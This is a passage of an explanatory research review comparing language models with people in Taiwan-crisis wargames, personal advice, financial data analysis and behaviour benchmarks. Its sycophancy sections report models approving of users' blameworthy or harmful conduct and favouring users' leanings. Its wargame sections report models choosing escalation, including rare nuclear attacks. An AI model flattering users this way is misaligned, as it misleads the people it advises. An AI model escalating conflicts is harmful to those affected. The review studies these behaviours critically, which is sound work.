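The president's priorities were to protect US service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of firing at the Chinese vessels by 17 points, despite the last one. The model may have given most weight to the first. All the human teams received the priorities, so the experiment can't show how they affected human decisions.

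### When the model simulates a discussion

Lamparth and colleagues also varied how much discussion a model wrote before choosing. Asking directly for the team's decision produced the least aggressive choices, and longer discussions produced more aggressive ones. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. Discussion also led every model to select more actions in total, which moved it further from the experts. Lamparth and colleagues chose a length of about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results, so some of the agreement they report may depend on that length.

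The simulated discussions were unlike the experts'. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that players should disagree more did not help. The players' backgrounds had no significant effect on the choices, even when everyone on the team was described as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. Real pacifists and sociopaths would surely choose differently from each other, so this is good evidence that these models could not reproduce the variety of a group of experts.

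The models behaved more consistently from one move to the next. The table shows how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it did in the first.

| Players | After aggressive actions | After de-escalatory actions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

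GPT-4 comes closest to the experts, but the experts' 65% could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The differences are not treatment effects, because the teams chose their own first moves. The definition of aggression is broad enough to include economic sanctions, preserving the status quo through deterrence, and leaving humans to choose the targets and fire. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

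### Newer models in wargames

Later wargames have tested more capable models, but mostly against each other. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

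These results are worrying, but they don't show that the models are more warlike than experts. The simulation may push any player towards escalation, for example by penalizing withdrawal. To find out, researchers would need to have experts play the same game. *AI Arms and Influence* calls for calibrating such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning.

The choice of model also matters. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Repeating the Taiwan game with current models would be easy because the human results and the materials are already public. Researchers could also ask the models for their own recommendations instead of asking them to imitate experts, which is closer to how a defence ministry would use them.

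## Personal advice: how often models and people approve of what someone did

People ask chatbots for advice about quarrels and relationships. In a 2025 survey of American singles, nearly half of those under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. Researchers compare chatbots' advice with advice from people.

The main worry about models' personal advice is *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. Earlier studies mostly measured it as agreement with false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models approve of a user's conduct more often than human advisers do. By this measure, a model can contradict a user and still be sycophantic. For example, if a user says they did something wrong and the model replies that they did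 what was right for them, the model rejects the user's claim but approves of their conduct.

### Three sets of questions

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of questions.

- The first set has 3,027 open requests for personal advice, each with a human answer. Nearly all of these answers are highly rated comments from the website Reddit, and a few come from professional advice columnists.
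- The second has 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the verdict went against the person who posted.
- The third has 6,560 single sentences from another Reddit forum about conduct that could cause harm, such as adding a supervisor's signature to a document without permission.

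| Questions | Approval by people | Average approval by models | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| Posts judged blameworthy | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| Harmful conduct | No data | 47% | Unknown |

The gaps are in percentage points, although the paper describes the first as "48% higher". In relative terms, models approved over 120% more often than people on the requests for advice. The paper's headline figure, that AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans, also makes sense only in percentage points, because a relative increase over a rate of zero is undefined.

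The 47% approval rate for harmful conduct is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. The models' rates ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. One of the sentences they judged describes a plan to keep someone waiting for a video call without giving a reason. GPT-5 treated this as a reasonable boundary, Gemini called it passive-aggressive, and sensible people might also disagree.

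### Turning written advice into a rate

To calculate these rates, researchers have to turn paragraphs of advice into choices. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort each answer into one of four categories: explicit disapproval, explicit approval, implicit approval and neutral. An answer that helps the user carry out a plan without commenting on it counts as implicit approval.

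Two human annotators who used all four categories agreed on only 49% of answers. When the comparison covered only explicit approval and disapproval, they agreed on 84%, and GPT-4o's labels also matched theirs well. Cheng and colleagues therefore based the main measure on explicit answers:

Approval rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

This makes the coding more reliable but leaves out most of the advice. The next table shows shares of *all* answers, based on the preprint's counts for the first set of questions, with the approval rate in the last column.

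| Adviser | Explicit approval | Explicit disapproval | Neither | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |

Mistral 7B explicitly approved about as often as people did, but its approval rate is twice theirs because it rarely disapproved. GPT-5 approved more often than people and disapproved less often. None of the eleven models disapproved in more than about 7% of its answers, so rare disapproval is the most consistent difference between models and people.

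Each adviser's rate includes only the requests on which that adviser took a clear position, so the rates also cover different requests. People may have spoken up mainly when something annoyed them. When Cheng and colleagues counted in other ways, such as treating implicit approval as approval, almost all the models still approved more often than people did.

For the forum posts, the models had to choose one of the forum's two verdicts. When they instead answered in free text, which GPT-4o sorted as before, their average approval rate was 56%, close to the original 51%.

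### A human rate of zero

The human rate on the forum posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with a verdict against the writer, so it doesn't show how often Reddit users approve in general. In one of the posts, the writer's group found no bins in a park and left their bags of trash hanging from a branch. Forum users replied that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

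The 51% shows that models often approve of people whom the forum blamed. It doesn't show that they are lenient in general, because a model that answered at random would approve of about 50%. Telling leniency from guessing also requires posts whose writers the forum found blameless. A model that approved of 51% of the blameworthy writers and 95% of the blameless ones would be lenient but able to tell them apart, while one that approved of 51% of both would be guessing. The preprint describes a balanced collection of 4,000 posts, but the 51% comes only from the blameworthy half.

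A verdict also doesn't show how many people disagreed with it, and neither does the majority answer to a moral dilemma. The preprint used each post's top comment as the verdict. If a quarter of the other commenters had sided with the writer, a randomly chosen commenter would approve about 25% of the time, and the gap would be about 26 points instead of 51. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding also holds when paid online workers judge the posts, which makes it less likely that one forum's habits explain the result.

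Even a large gap might not be sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that models and people often disagree about morality anyway, and the gap may reflect that broader disagreement. Perhaps GPT-4o would excuse the bags on the branch no matter who was asking. One way to test this is to have the park's cleaner describe the same incident. If the model sides with whoever is asking, it is following the user, but if it sides with the visitor both times, it judges the case differently from the forum.

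### Strangers and friends

Reddit commenters have no stake in the conflict and will probably never meet the person who posted. A friend may know both sides and faces the consequences of giving bad advice or causing offence. That could make a friend gentler than a stranger, or more willing to say something unwelcome.

Meng's (2026) letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, agrees that training on user satisfaction can bias models towards agreement but raises questions about the method. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI in several roles, such as adviser, editor and assistant. They chose uninvolved third parties as their baseline because users often see AI as a neutral source. They consider it an open question whether people closer to the user would differ from the models more or less.

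So the 48-point gap is a reasonable measure for someone who expects a chatbot to act as an impartial outsider, but it is little evidence of whether the chatbot is more indulgent than someone close to the user, such as a sister.

### Live human advisers

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a more even comparison by giving human and AI advisers the same task. It argues that Reddit is a poor baseline because its users tend to be argumentative. In the experiment, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some chatted by text about the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

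Maier and colleagues classified the advice by adapting the instructions that Cheng and colleagues had written for sorting answers. They counted both implicit and explicit approval, and they included neutral conversations in the total.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, explicitly or implicitly | 87% | 47% |
| Challenged the plan | 0% | 3% |
| Neither | 13% | 50% |
| Average words per conversation | 525 | 65 |
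| Suggested an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 |

The model approved far more often than human advisers did, but the humans explicitly disapproved only 3% of the time. When they didn't approve, they nearly always took no position. On Reddit, people had explicitly disapproved in 19% of their answers to requests for advice. This difference fits the argument that Reddit is unusually critical, although there is also less to object to in how someone splits a prize than in a family quarrel.

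Effort may explain part of the 40-point gap in approval. The human advisers were strangers in a paid study, and someone who writes 65 words has less room to express approval than a model that writes 525. The model was also more likely to share facts about the charity and to give reasons for its recommendations. Participants rated the model as more rational, more trustworthy and more inclined to agree with them than the human advisers were.

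People who talked to the model then gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but compared with no advice, the model's effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase. The large difference in approval did not produce a correspondingly large difference in donations.

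The model's advice also differed from its own choice. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In conversation, it suggested giving less than £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to the people it was advising. A model's own choices in a dictator game may therefore be a poor guide to what it will recommend to users.

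### From approval to decisions

Cheng and colleagues found effects on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

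People who received approval were more convinced they were in the right, by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. Yet they rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to use the same adviser again.

This is strong evidence that approving and disapproving advisers leave people with different views of the same conflict. Every participant received one of the two kinds of reply, so it doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have asked nobody. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some or all of the difference by making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral condition as a limitation, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

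*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money, investing, estimating a tax bill and judging a public policy. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice, either without a chat or after a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

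The chatbot was sycophantic even without that instruction. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It was also 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration to users whose leaning that consideration supported than to users leaning the other way. Both groups faced the same decision, so the chatbot's own opinion can't explain this difference. The comparison therefore avoids the problem that a model may judge a case differently from people.

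If such advice pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, those leaning towards a high choice and those leaning towards a low one would end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this with the effect of the chat on each group's final choice, in standard deviations:

Change in the gap = effect on people leaning high − effect on people leaning low = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

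People leaning high chose lower after the chat, and people leaning low chose higher. The two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and the chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. The estimated effect was in the same direction in 25 of the 30 decisions, though many of the individual effects were too small to be statistically significant. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had instead expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups apart.

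The likely reason is that the advice still contained useful information. If 62% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, 38% did not, and the user may not have thought of some of those. The two groups moved closer together when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. In decisions with a correct answer, people also became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than once a week moved less from their first leaning.

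With the extra instruction, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chat, so the added sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice. A chatbot's sycophancy can therefore push people towards their first leaning even while its advice as a whole moves them away from it. Finding out which effect is larger requires an experiment that compares people's decisions with and without the advice, because it can't be determined from how often a model approves or how far that is from the human rate.

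To check whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All the models raised more supporting than opposing arguments, though about three quarters were less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment. There was no clear trend since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann compared each model's arguments with an even split, so the results don't show that models favour the user's side more than a human adviser would.

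The two studies also seem to disagree about whether users want sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the approving chatbot, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Both findings could be true, because people may prefer a supportive adviser to one that always finds fault but not want more support than chatbots already give.

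The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were mostly about money, and many had small stakes. Someone who is angry with a partner may be less open to the opposing 38%, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. A direct test would be to randomly assign people with a current conflict to an ordinary chatbot, a friend or no adviser, and ask them a few weeks later whether they had apologised.

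## Data analysis: the same dataset given to 164 research teams and to a model

Analysing a dataset requires several decisions, each of which can change the result. To find out whether a market has become more efficient, a researcher has to choose a measure of efficiency, decide whether to calculate it by day, month or year, pick a statistical model to estimate the trend, and decide what to do with extreme values. An equally competent researcher could choose differently at every step and report a different trend from the same data.

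*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these choices matter. Its project, #fincap, gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018 for EuroStoxx 50 index futures, contracts that track the share prices of large companies in the euro area. For each of six features of the market, every team estimated the average yearly change in per cent and tested the hypothesis that the feature had not changed.

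A *nonstandard error* is the uncertainty that comes from researchers analysing the same data differently. Menkveld and colleagues measured it by the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the estimates. For market efficiency, the median estimate was −1.1% a year and the interquartile range was 6.7 percentage points. Sampling error alone, as the typical team calculated it, would produce a range of about 3.4 points. The teams then read reviews of their work and saw the five best-rated papers, and by the final stage the interquartile ranges had shrunk by 47%.

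In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the assignment and compared its estimates with the teams' first estimates, made before they received any feedback.

### The assignment for GPT-5.2

Because the data are confidential, the model received only the project's instructions, a description of the variables and the first few lines of one file. It then wrote a Python program, which Huang and colleagues ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or left out results, the model got the error message and tried again, up to eight times. They collected 158 analyses, each from a separate run.

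To compare the methods, the researchers mapped every human and AI analysis onto a common set of paths from #fincap. Each decision is a *fork*, and a path takes one option at each fork. The analysis of market efficiency has seven forks, which give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 paths. The analysis of the clients' share of trading volume has six forks and 288 paths. The human teams had described their choices in a survey. For the AI analyses, a separate GPT-5.2 process read each program and picked the closest option at each fork.

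| Choice | Teams, efficiency | GPT-5.2, efficiency | Teams, client volume | GPT-5.2, client volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: straight-line trend | 36% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Model: average relative change | 58% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Daily data | 32% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Monthly data | 23% | 24% | 21% | 82% |
| Yearly data | 45% | 75% | 41% | 15% |
| Trims or caps outliers | 34% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
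| Removes the market's opening and closing periods | 24% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Excludes weeks when contracts expire | 16% | 1% | 16% | 1% |

The straight-line model fits a line to the measure over time. The relative-change model calculates the percentage change from each period to the next and averages those changes. A few teams used a third model, based on logarithms.

GPT-5.2 varied from run to run on some analysis choices. It measured client volume in euros in 51% of runs and in number of contracts in the rest, while 70% of teams used number of contracts. For market efficiency, it chose between the two main measures in about the same proportions as the teams did.

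### How the estimates differed

Huang and colleagues compared the estimates with the *two-sample Anderson-Darling test*, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. For any value *x*, let *F*ₕ be the share of human estimates at or below *x*, and *F*ₐ the same share for the AI. If both samples come from one distribution, these shares should be close at every *x*. The test adds up the squared gaps between them:

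AD = (*n*ₕ*n*ₐ / *N*) ∫ (*F*ₕ − *F*ₐ)² / [*F*(1 − *F*)] d*F*

Here *n*ₕ and *n*ₐ are the sample sizes, *N* is their sum, and *F* is the share of the combined sample at or below *x*. Because *F*(1 − *F*) is small near both ends of the distribution, gaps among very low or very high estimates count for more. The published figures use a rescaled version of the statistic. When the two distributions are the same, it averages zero and exceeds about 3.75 less than 1% of the time.

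The table shows the estimates as the teams and the model reported them. Medians are in per cent a year and ranges are in percentage points.

| Feature of the market | Median, GPT-5.2 | Median, teams | Interquartile range, GPT-5.2 | Interquartile range, teams | Test statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Trading cost of market orders | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
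| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 73.5 |
| Clients' trading cost | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Market orders as a share of client trades | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 52.0 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 | 14.2 |

The test finds a significant difference for every feature except the trading cost of market orders. It uses only the rank order of the estimates, so a large statistic does not mean that they are far apart. Client volume has the largest statistic, although the human and AI medians differ by only 0.4 points. Nearly all the AI estimates were about −3.7%, so at least 90% of them are below −3.6%, compared with at most a quarter of the human estimates.

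Huang and colleagues conclude that the medians differ more for features that take more decisions to measure, such as efficiency. This is true in percentage points, but relative to how much the teams disagreed, the gap is larger for client volume (33% of the teams' interquartile range) than for efficiency (13%).

They also describe the AI estimates as generally less spread out, but the AI's interquartile range was narrower for only three of the six features, equal for one and wider for two. The range that holds the middle 80% of estimates supports the claim better, since it was narrower for the AI on five features. GPT-5.2 differed from the teams mostly in producing fewer extreme estimates.

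The exception is the share of client trades made through market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. A tenth of the AI runs produced estimates that this share grew by 120% a year or more, which is hardly possible for a share that can't exceed 100%. The likely cause is that the field identifying market orders starts only in November 2009, and the code in these runs treated the earlier blanks as "no market orders", which would create an enormous apparent increase. If so, these estimates result from a coding error rather than an unusual choice of method.

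### Tracing the gap to single decisions

To find out which decisions matter, Huang and colleagues computed a second estimate for each analysis, using standard code to carry out exactly the choices listed in its path. These reconstructed estimates differ only because of those choices.

| Feature of the market | Median, GPT-5.2 | Median, teams | Interquartile range, GPT-5.2 | Interquartile range, teams | Test statistic |
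| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market efficiency | 3.5 | −4.8 | 3.5 | 28.2 | 107.1 |
| Trading cost of market orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 354.1 | 26.2 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.8 | −3.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 93.5 |
| Clients' trading cost | 2.6 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Market orders as a share of client trades | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 30.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.1 | −4.4 | 9.0 | 60,228 | 35.3 |

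They then used *quantile regression*. Ordinary regression estimates how a choice changes the average result, but averages are nearly useless here. One team's reported estimate of +74,491% pulled the human average for efficiency up to +446%. Quantile regression estimates how a choice changes the median, or any other point in the distribution. With a single yes-or-no choice, it amounts to comparing two groups:

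Effect on the median = median of estimates that use the option − median of estimates that do not

An option can contribute to the gap between AI and people only if it changes the estimates and the two groups choose it at different rates. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply the two:

Importance = effect on the median × (AI share − human share)

For the relative-change model and market efficiency, the calculation goes like this:

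1. Analyses that use relative changes have a median 2.83 points lower than the others.
2. No AI run used them, compared with 58% of teams, a difference of −0.58.
3. The importance is −2.83 × −0.58 = 1.64, so avoiding this model pushed the AI's median up.

The straight-line model, the other option in the same decision, contributes 1.42. The next largest contribution, 0.47, comes from how the analyses measured efficiency. GPT-5.2 usually compared daily with monthly price movements, while most teams compared movements over minutes. Leaving outliers unchanged contributes 0.20. For client volume, the statistical model and the use of daily data matter about equally.

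These scores rank the decisions but do not measure how much of the gap each one accounts for. The largest is 1.64, while the reconstructed medians for efficiency are 8.3 points apart. Choices at different forks also tend to go together, especially in the AI runs, so one fork's score can include another's effect. Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two forks, one of which had a much larger effect, and it ranked them correctly. But the choices at those two forks were independent, so the simulation did not test whether the method ranks forks correctly when choices go together.

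A second method in the paper gives a different ranking. It drops every analysis that uses a given option and measures how far the Anderson-Darling statistic falls. For efficiency, dropping the analyses that kept the expiry weeks lowers the statistic from 107.1 to 3.5, the largest fall for any option. However, only one AI run excluded those weeks, so the 3.5 comes from comparing 27 teams with a single run, and very little can be concluded from it.

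A more serious limitation is that the reconstruction greatly enlarges the gap it is meant to explain. The medians for efficiency differ by 8.3 points in the reconstructed estimates but by 0.9 in the reported ones. Menkveld and colleagues warned that reconstructed estimates predict teams' reported estimates poorly, because the forks cover only a few of the decisions in a real analysis. The evidence that GPT-5.2 makes different choices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those choices explain the difference in its reported results.

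### The extreme estimates that the AI avoids

After reconstruction, a tenth of the human estimates for efficiency are below −13,000% per year, while the lowest AI estimate is −7%. Most of the extreme values come from combining daily data with relative changes. In the #fincap data, the relative-change model gives a median of −4.56% with yearly data, −200% with monthly data and −23,000% with daily data. The straight-line model shows no such pattern.

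For example, suppose a measure alternates daily between 1 and 2, so it has no trend. Its relative changes alternate between +100% and −50%, which average +25% a day. Over 250 trading days, that adds up to +6,250% a year. A straight line fitted to the same values would be almost flat.

Huang and colleagues attribute the extreme values to Jensen's inequality, a mathematical result about averages, and describe the bias as downward. This doesn't seem to be a full explanation, because noise pushes the estimate up in the example, and the same combination of choices produces very large positive estimates for client volume. The efficiency estimates may be negative because some measures capture inefficiency, so a large increase in the measure counts as a fall in efficiency.

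The teams seldom reported such numbers. The lowest estimate any team submitted for efficiency was −171%. Many teams probably noticed an absurd result and changed something that isn't on the list of forks. But a few teams submitted extreme figures for other features, including one below −6,000,000% for clients' trading cost.

### Why "errors" is in quotation marks

Huang and colleagues define an AI error as a departure from the distribution of human results, which they treat as a guide to accepted practice. They do not claim that the AI is wrong whenever it makes such an error. For example, avoiding daily relative changes counts as an error but removes a bias, so they call this error "benevolent". Menkveld, who worked on both projects, wrote in a blog post that the AI's results are recognizable because they have no left tail.

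O'Donovan (2026), who discussed *AI "Errors"* at a finance conference in Singapore, argued that the paper should keep "errors" for clear mistakes, such as faulty code or wrong units, and call defensible but unusual choices "divergences". The runs that found market orders growing by 120% a year would probably be errors, and the preference for straight-line trends would be a divergence. He noted that without a known true answer, a gap between AI and people could also reflect human failures or a vague assignment.

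### One model against many teams

O'Donovan's second objection is that a narrower spread is partly built into the comparison, because repeated runs of one model are closer to one team's repeated attempts than to the work of 164 teams. The same problem applies to the games and surveys. It does not affect the finding about which methods GPT-5.2 prefers. Someone who gives it this analysis will almost certainly get a straight-line trend and no treatment of outliers.

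Huang and colleagues also ran three older OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and describe their choices as similar. The models did choose similarly on data cleaning, which was almost absent from all 620 runs, and on daily data, which seven runs used. They differed much more on the statistical model, the decision that matters most for efficiency. Excluding GPT-5.2's 158 runs, about 37% of the remaining 462 used relative changes and 62% used a straight-line trend. Of these four models, therefore, only GPT-5.2 avoided relative changes completely.

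The same pattern appears in models from another company. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave a similar assignment, with American data, to 150 agents based on two Claude models, and all 150 fitted a trend line. They suggest the assignment's wording may be partly responsible, because asking for an average change per year favours a trend line. GPT-5.2's prompt had similar wording, but so did the human teams' instructions, and most teams still chose relative changes. An earlier version of the study, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, reports that one of the two Claude models preferred daily data, so not all AI systems avoid it. Results may also differ by subject. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), one agent matched the variety of human methods on a question about immigration and social policy.

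Some of GPT-5.2's choices may come from the set-up. A researcher who plots the data and sees a strange spike has a reason to treat outliers, but GPT-5.2 wrote its code without seeing the data. Its prompt also included an instruction to calculate the measures "month by month", apparently to save memory, which may have discouraged daily analysis. O'Donovan pointed out that the teams had to write a paper and justify their choices, while the model got one long prompt and no feedback on its method. He suggested requiring it to discuss outliers and data frequency, or to plan, criticise and revise its analysis, and asked whether the problem lies in the model or the prompt.

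The classification of methods is another weak point. GPT-5.2 labelled the AI programs, while the human researchers described their own work and rated how well the listed options matched it, averaging 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. Huang and colleagues did not give the list of forks to the process that wrote the code, so the labelling could not influence the analyses. But GPT-5.2 had to pick the nearest option even when none fitted well, and it may misread code in the same way each time. Having people classify a sample of the programs would show how often the labels are right.

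The human teams also varied in quality, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the best ones, judged by the researchers' records, the reproducibility of their code and their reviews. These teams' medians were close to those of the full human sample, but only eight teams qualified, which O'Donovan considered too few for a firm conclusion. In the reconstructed estimates, the eight teams' results varied less than GPT-5.2's on both measures of trading cost, so the claim that AI results vary less than human results may not hold for the best researchers.

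### Testing whether the model knew the study

Versions of the #fincap paper have been public since 2021, so GPT-5.2's training data may include them. Huang and colleagues checked for this contamination with a *text-completion test*. They gave GPT-5.2 the first half of each of three passages from the paper and asked it to continue. A model that had memorised the text should reproduce the rest, but GPT-5.2's continuation differed from the original each time. In a passage about the participants, it invented figures for their years of experience.

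The test can detect memorised wording but not knowledge of the findings, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out exposure. When GPT-5.2 continued the abstract, it referred to evidence "in finance", although the half it had received did not mention finance. This hints at prior exposure to the findings, but it could be chance, or something else in the prompt may have suggested finance.

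A leak might make the model's choices less like the teams', although Huang and colleagues argue that any leak would make them more alike, so the true gap would be even larger. The #fincap paper warns that daily relative changes produce very unreliable estimates, and the prompt named the paper when it told the model not to draw on it. A model that had learned the warning might therefore avoid the method.

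## Why models' choices vary less than people's

GPT-4's equal splits and GPT-5.2's straight-line trends are single cases. *BehaviorBench* measures how narrow models' answers are across a wider range of tasks. Nine of its twelve tasks compare distributions, with a model predicting moves in MobLab's economic games, answers to a personality questionnaire, or traits such as a person's age. The table covers five of the 20 models, some of which have newer successors.

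| Model | Spread ratio | Gap between averages | Rank for individuals | Rank for distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 4 | 11 |
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 | 18 | 2 |

The gap between average answers is measured in human standard deviations, and both this gap and the spread ratio are averaged over the nine tasks. The leading general-purpose models' answers have 0.53 to 0.70 times the spread of people's. The ratio is 0.93 for Centaur, which was trained on the Psych-101 experiments, although its average answers are further from people's than Opus 5's are.

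Across tasks, even the closest of the 20 models averaged 4.6 times the distance from people that chance alone would produce. The best result was about 1.3 times that distance for filling in one missing questionnaire answer, and about 9 times for predicting a person's first move in a game from their moves in other games.

A model can predict individuals well and still get the distribution wrong, because it can score well on individual accuracy, as in the agreement scores for moral dilemmas, by always giving the most common answer.

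*BehaviorBench* separates the two kinds of score, but it also reduces each to a single ranking. A model's rank depends on the share of other models it beats, averaged over tasks, so a small lead counts as much as a large one. The ranking for individuals also includes an economics contest, in which Centaur answered 38% of the questions correctly and Opus 4.6 answered 96%. Centaur's 18th place therefore reflects its contest score as well as its predictions about people.

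### Comparing one model with a crowd

One model's choices can be expected to vary somewhat less than those of many people. By the earlier rough estimate, a single respondent's answers to an evenly divided question would have about 62% of the whole sample's standard deviation. The general-purpose models' ratios are close to that.

But this comparison only fits tests in which the model gets no information about a particular person, and *BehaviorBench* has one such task. In its dictator game, all nine commercial models were the same distance from people, 25.8 points out of 100, probably because every model gave the same amount, likely half, in every run. Nine randomly chosen people would almost never all give the same amount.

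In the other eight tasks that compare distributions, the model sees information about a different person each time, so it has a chance to reproduce the differences between people. Saxena and colleagues also gave language models varied profiles, from 1,000 American households, which included age, state, education and income. They asked what each household would do with 10% more or 10% less income. The answers from seven of the nine model versions were further from the human distribution than an even spread over the seven possible answers.

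Personas don't solve the problem because a short profile is a weak predictor of what someone will choose. If a profile accounts for 36% of the variance in people's answers, and a model always gives the average answer for that profile, its spread ratio will be √0.36, or 0.6. To match the spread of people's answers, the model would also have to vary its answers within a profile.

Opus 5's results on the questionnaire fit this explanation. When it was given only a person's demographics, its distance from the human distribution was 0.73. The distance fell to 0.48 when it was given the person's earlier answers, and to 0.34 when it was given all 49 other answers. The noise floor was about 0.26 each time. So some of the narrowness in tests without personas comes from comparing one model with many people, but something else must make models give the typical answer when a profile fits several answers.

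### What post-training does

Base models learn to predict text by many different writers, while post-training rewards the kinds of answer that suit an assistant. To find out what this does to the match with people, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models of that time. Their score uses the total variation distance (TV):

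Score = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread)]

A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than an even spread over the options scores 0. The score's denominator is an average over each dataset, because it would otherwise be zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Their measure of disagreement is normalised entropy. With *p* as the share of people who choose each of *K* options:

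Disagreement = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*

Disagreement is measured from 0, when everybody agrees, to 1, when the answers are spread evenly. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the models' scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 0.8, roughly a 76–24 split on a two-option question. On the most divided questions, the post-trained models did worse than the base models.

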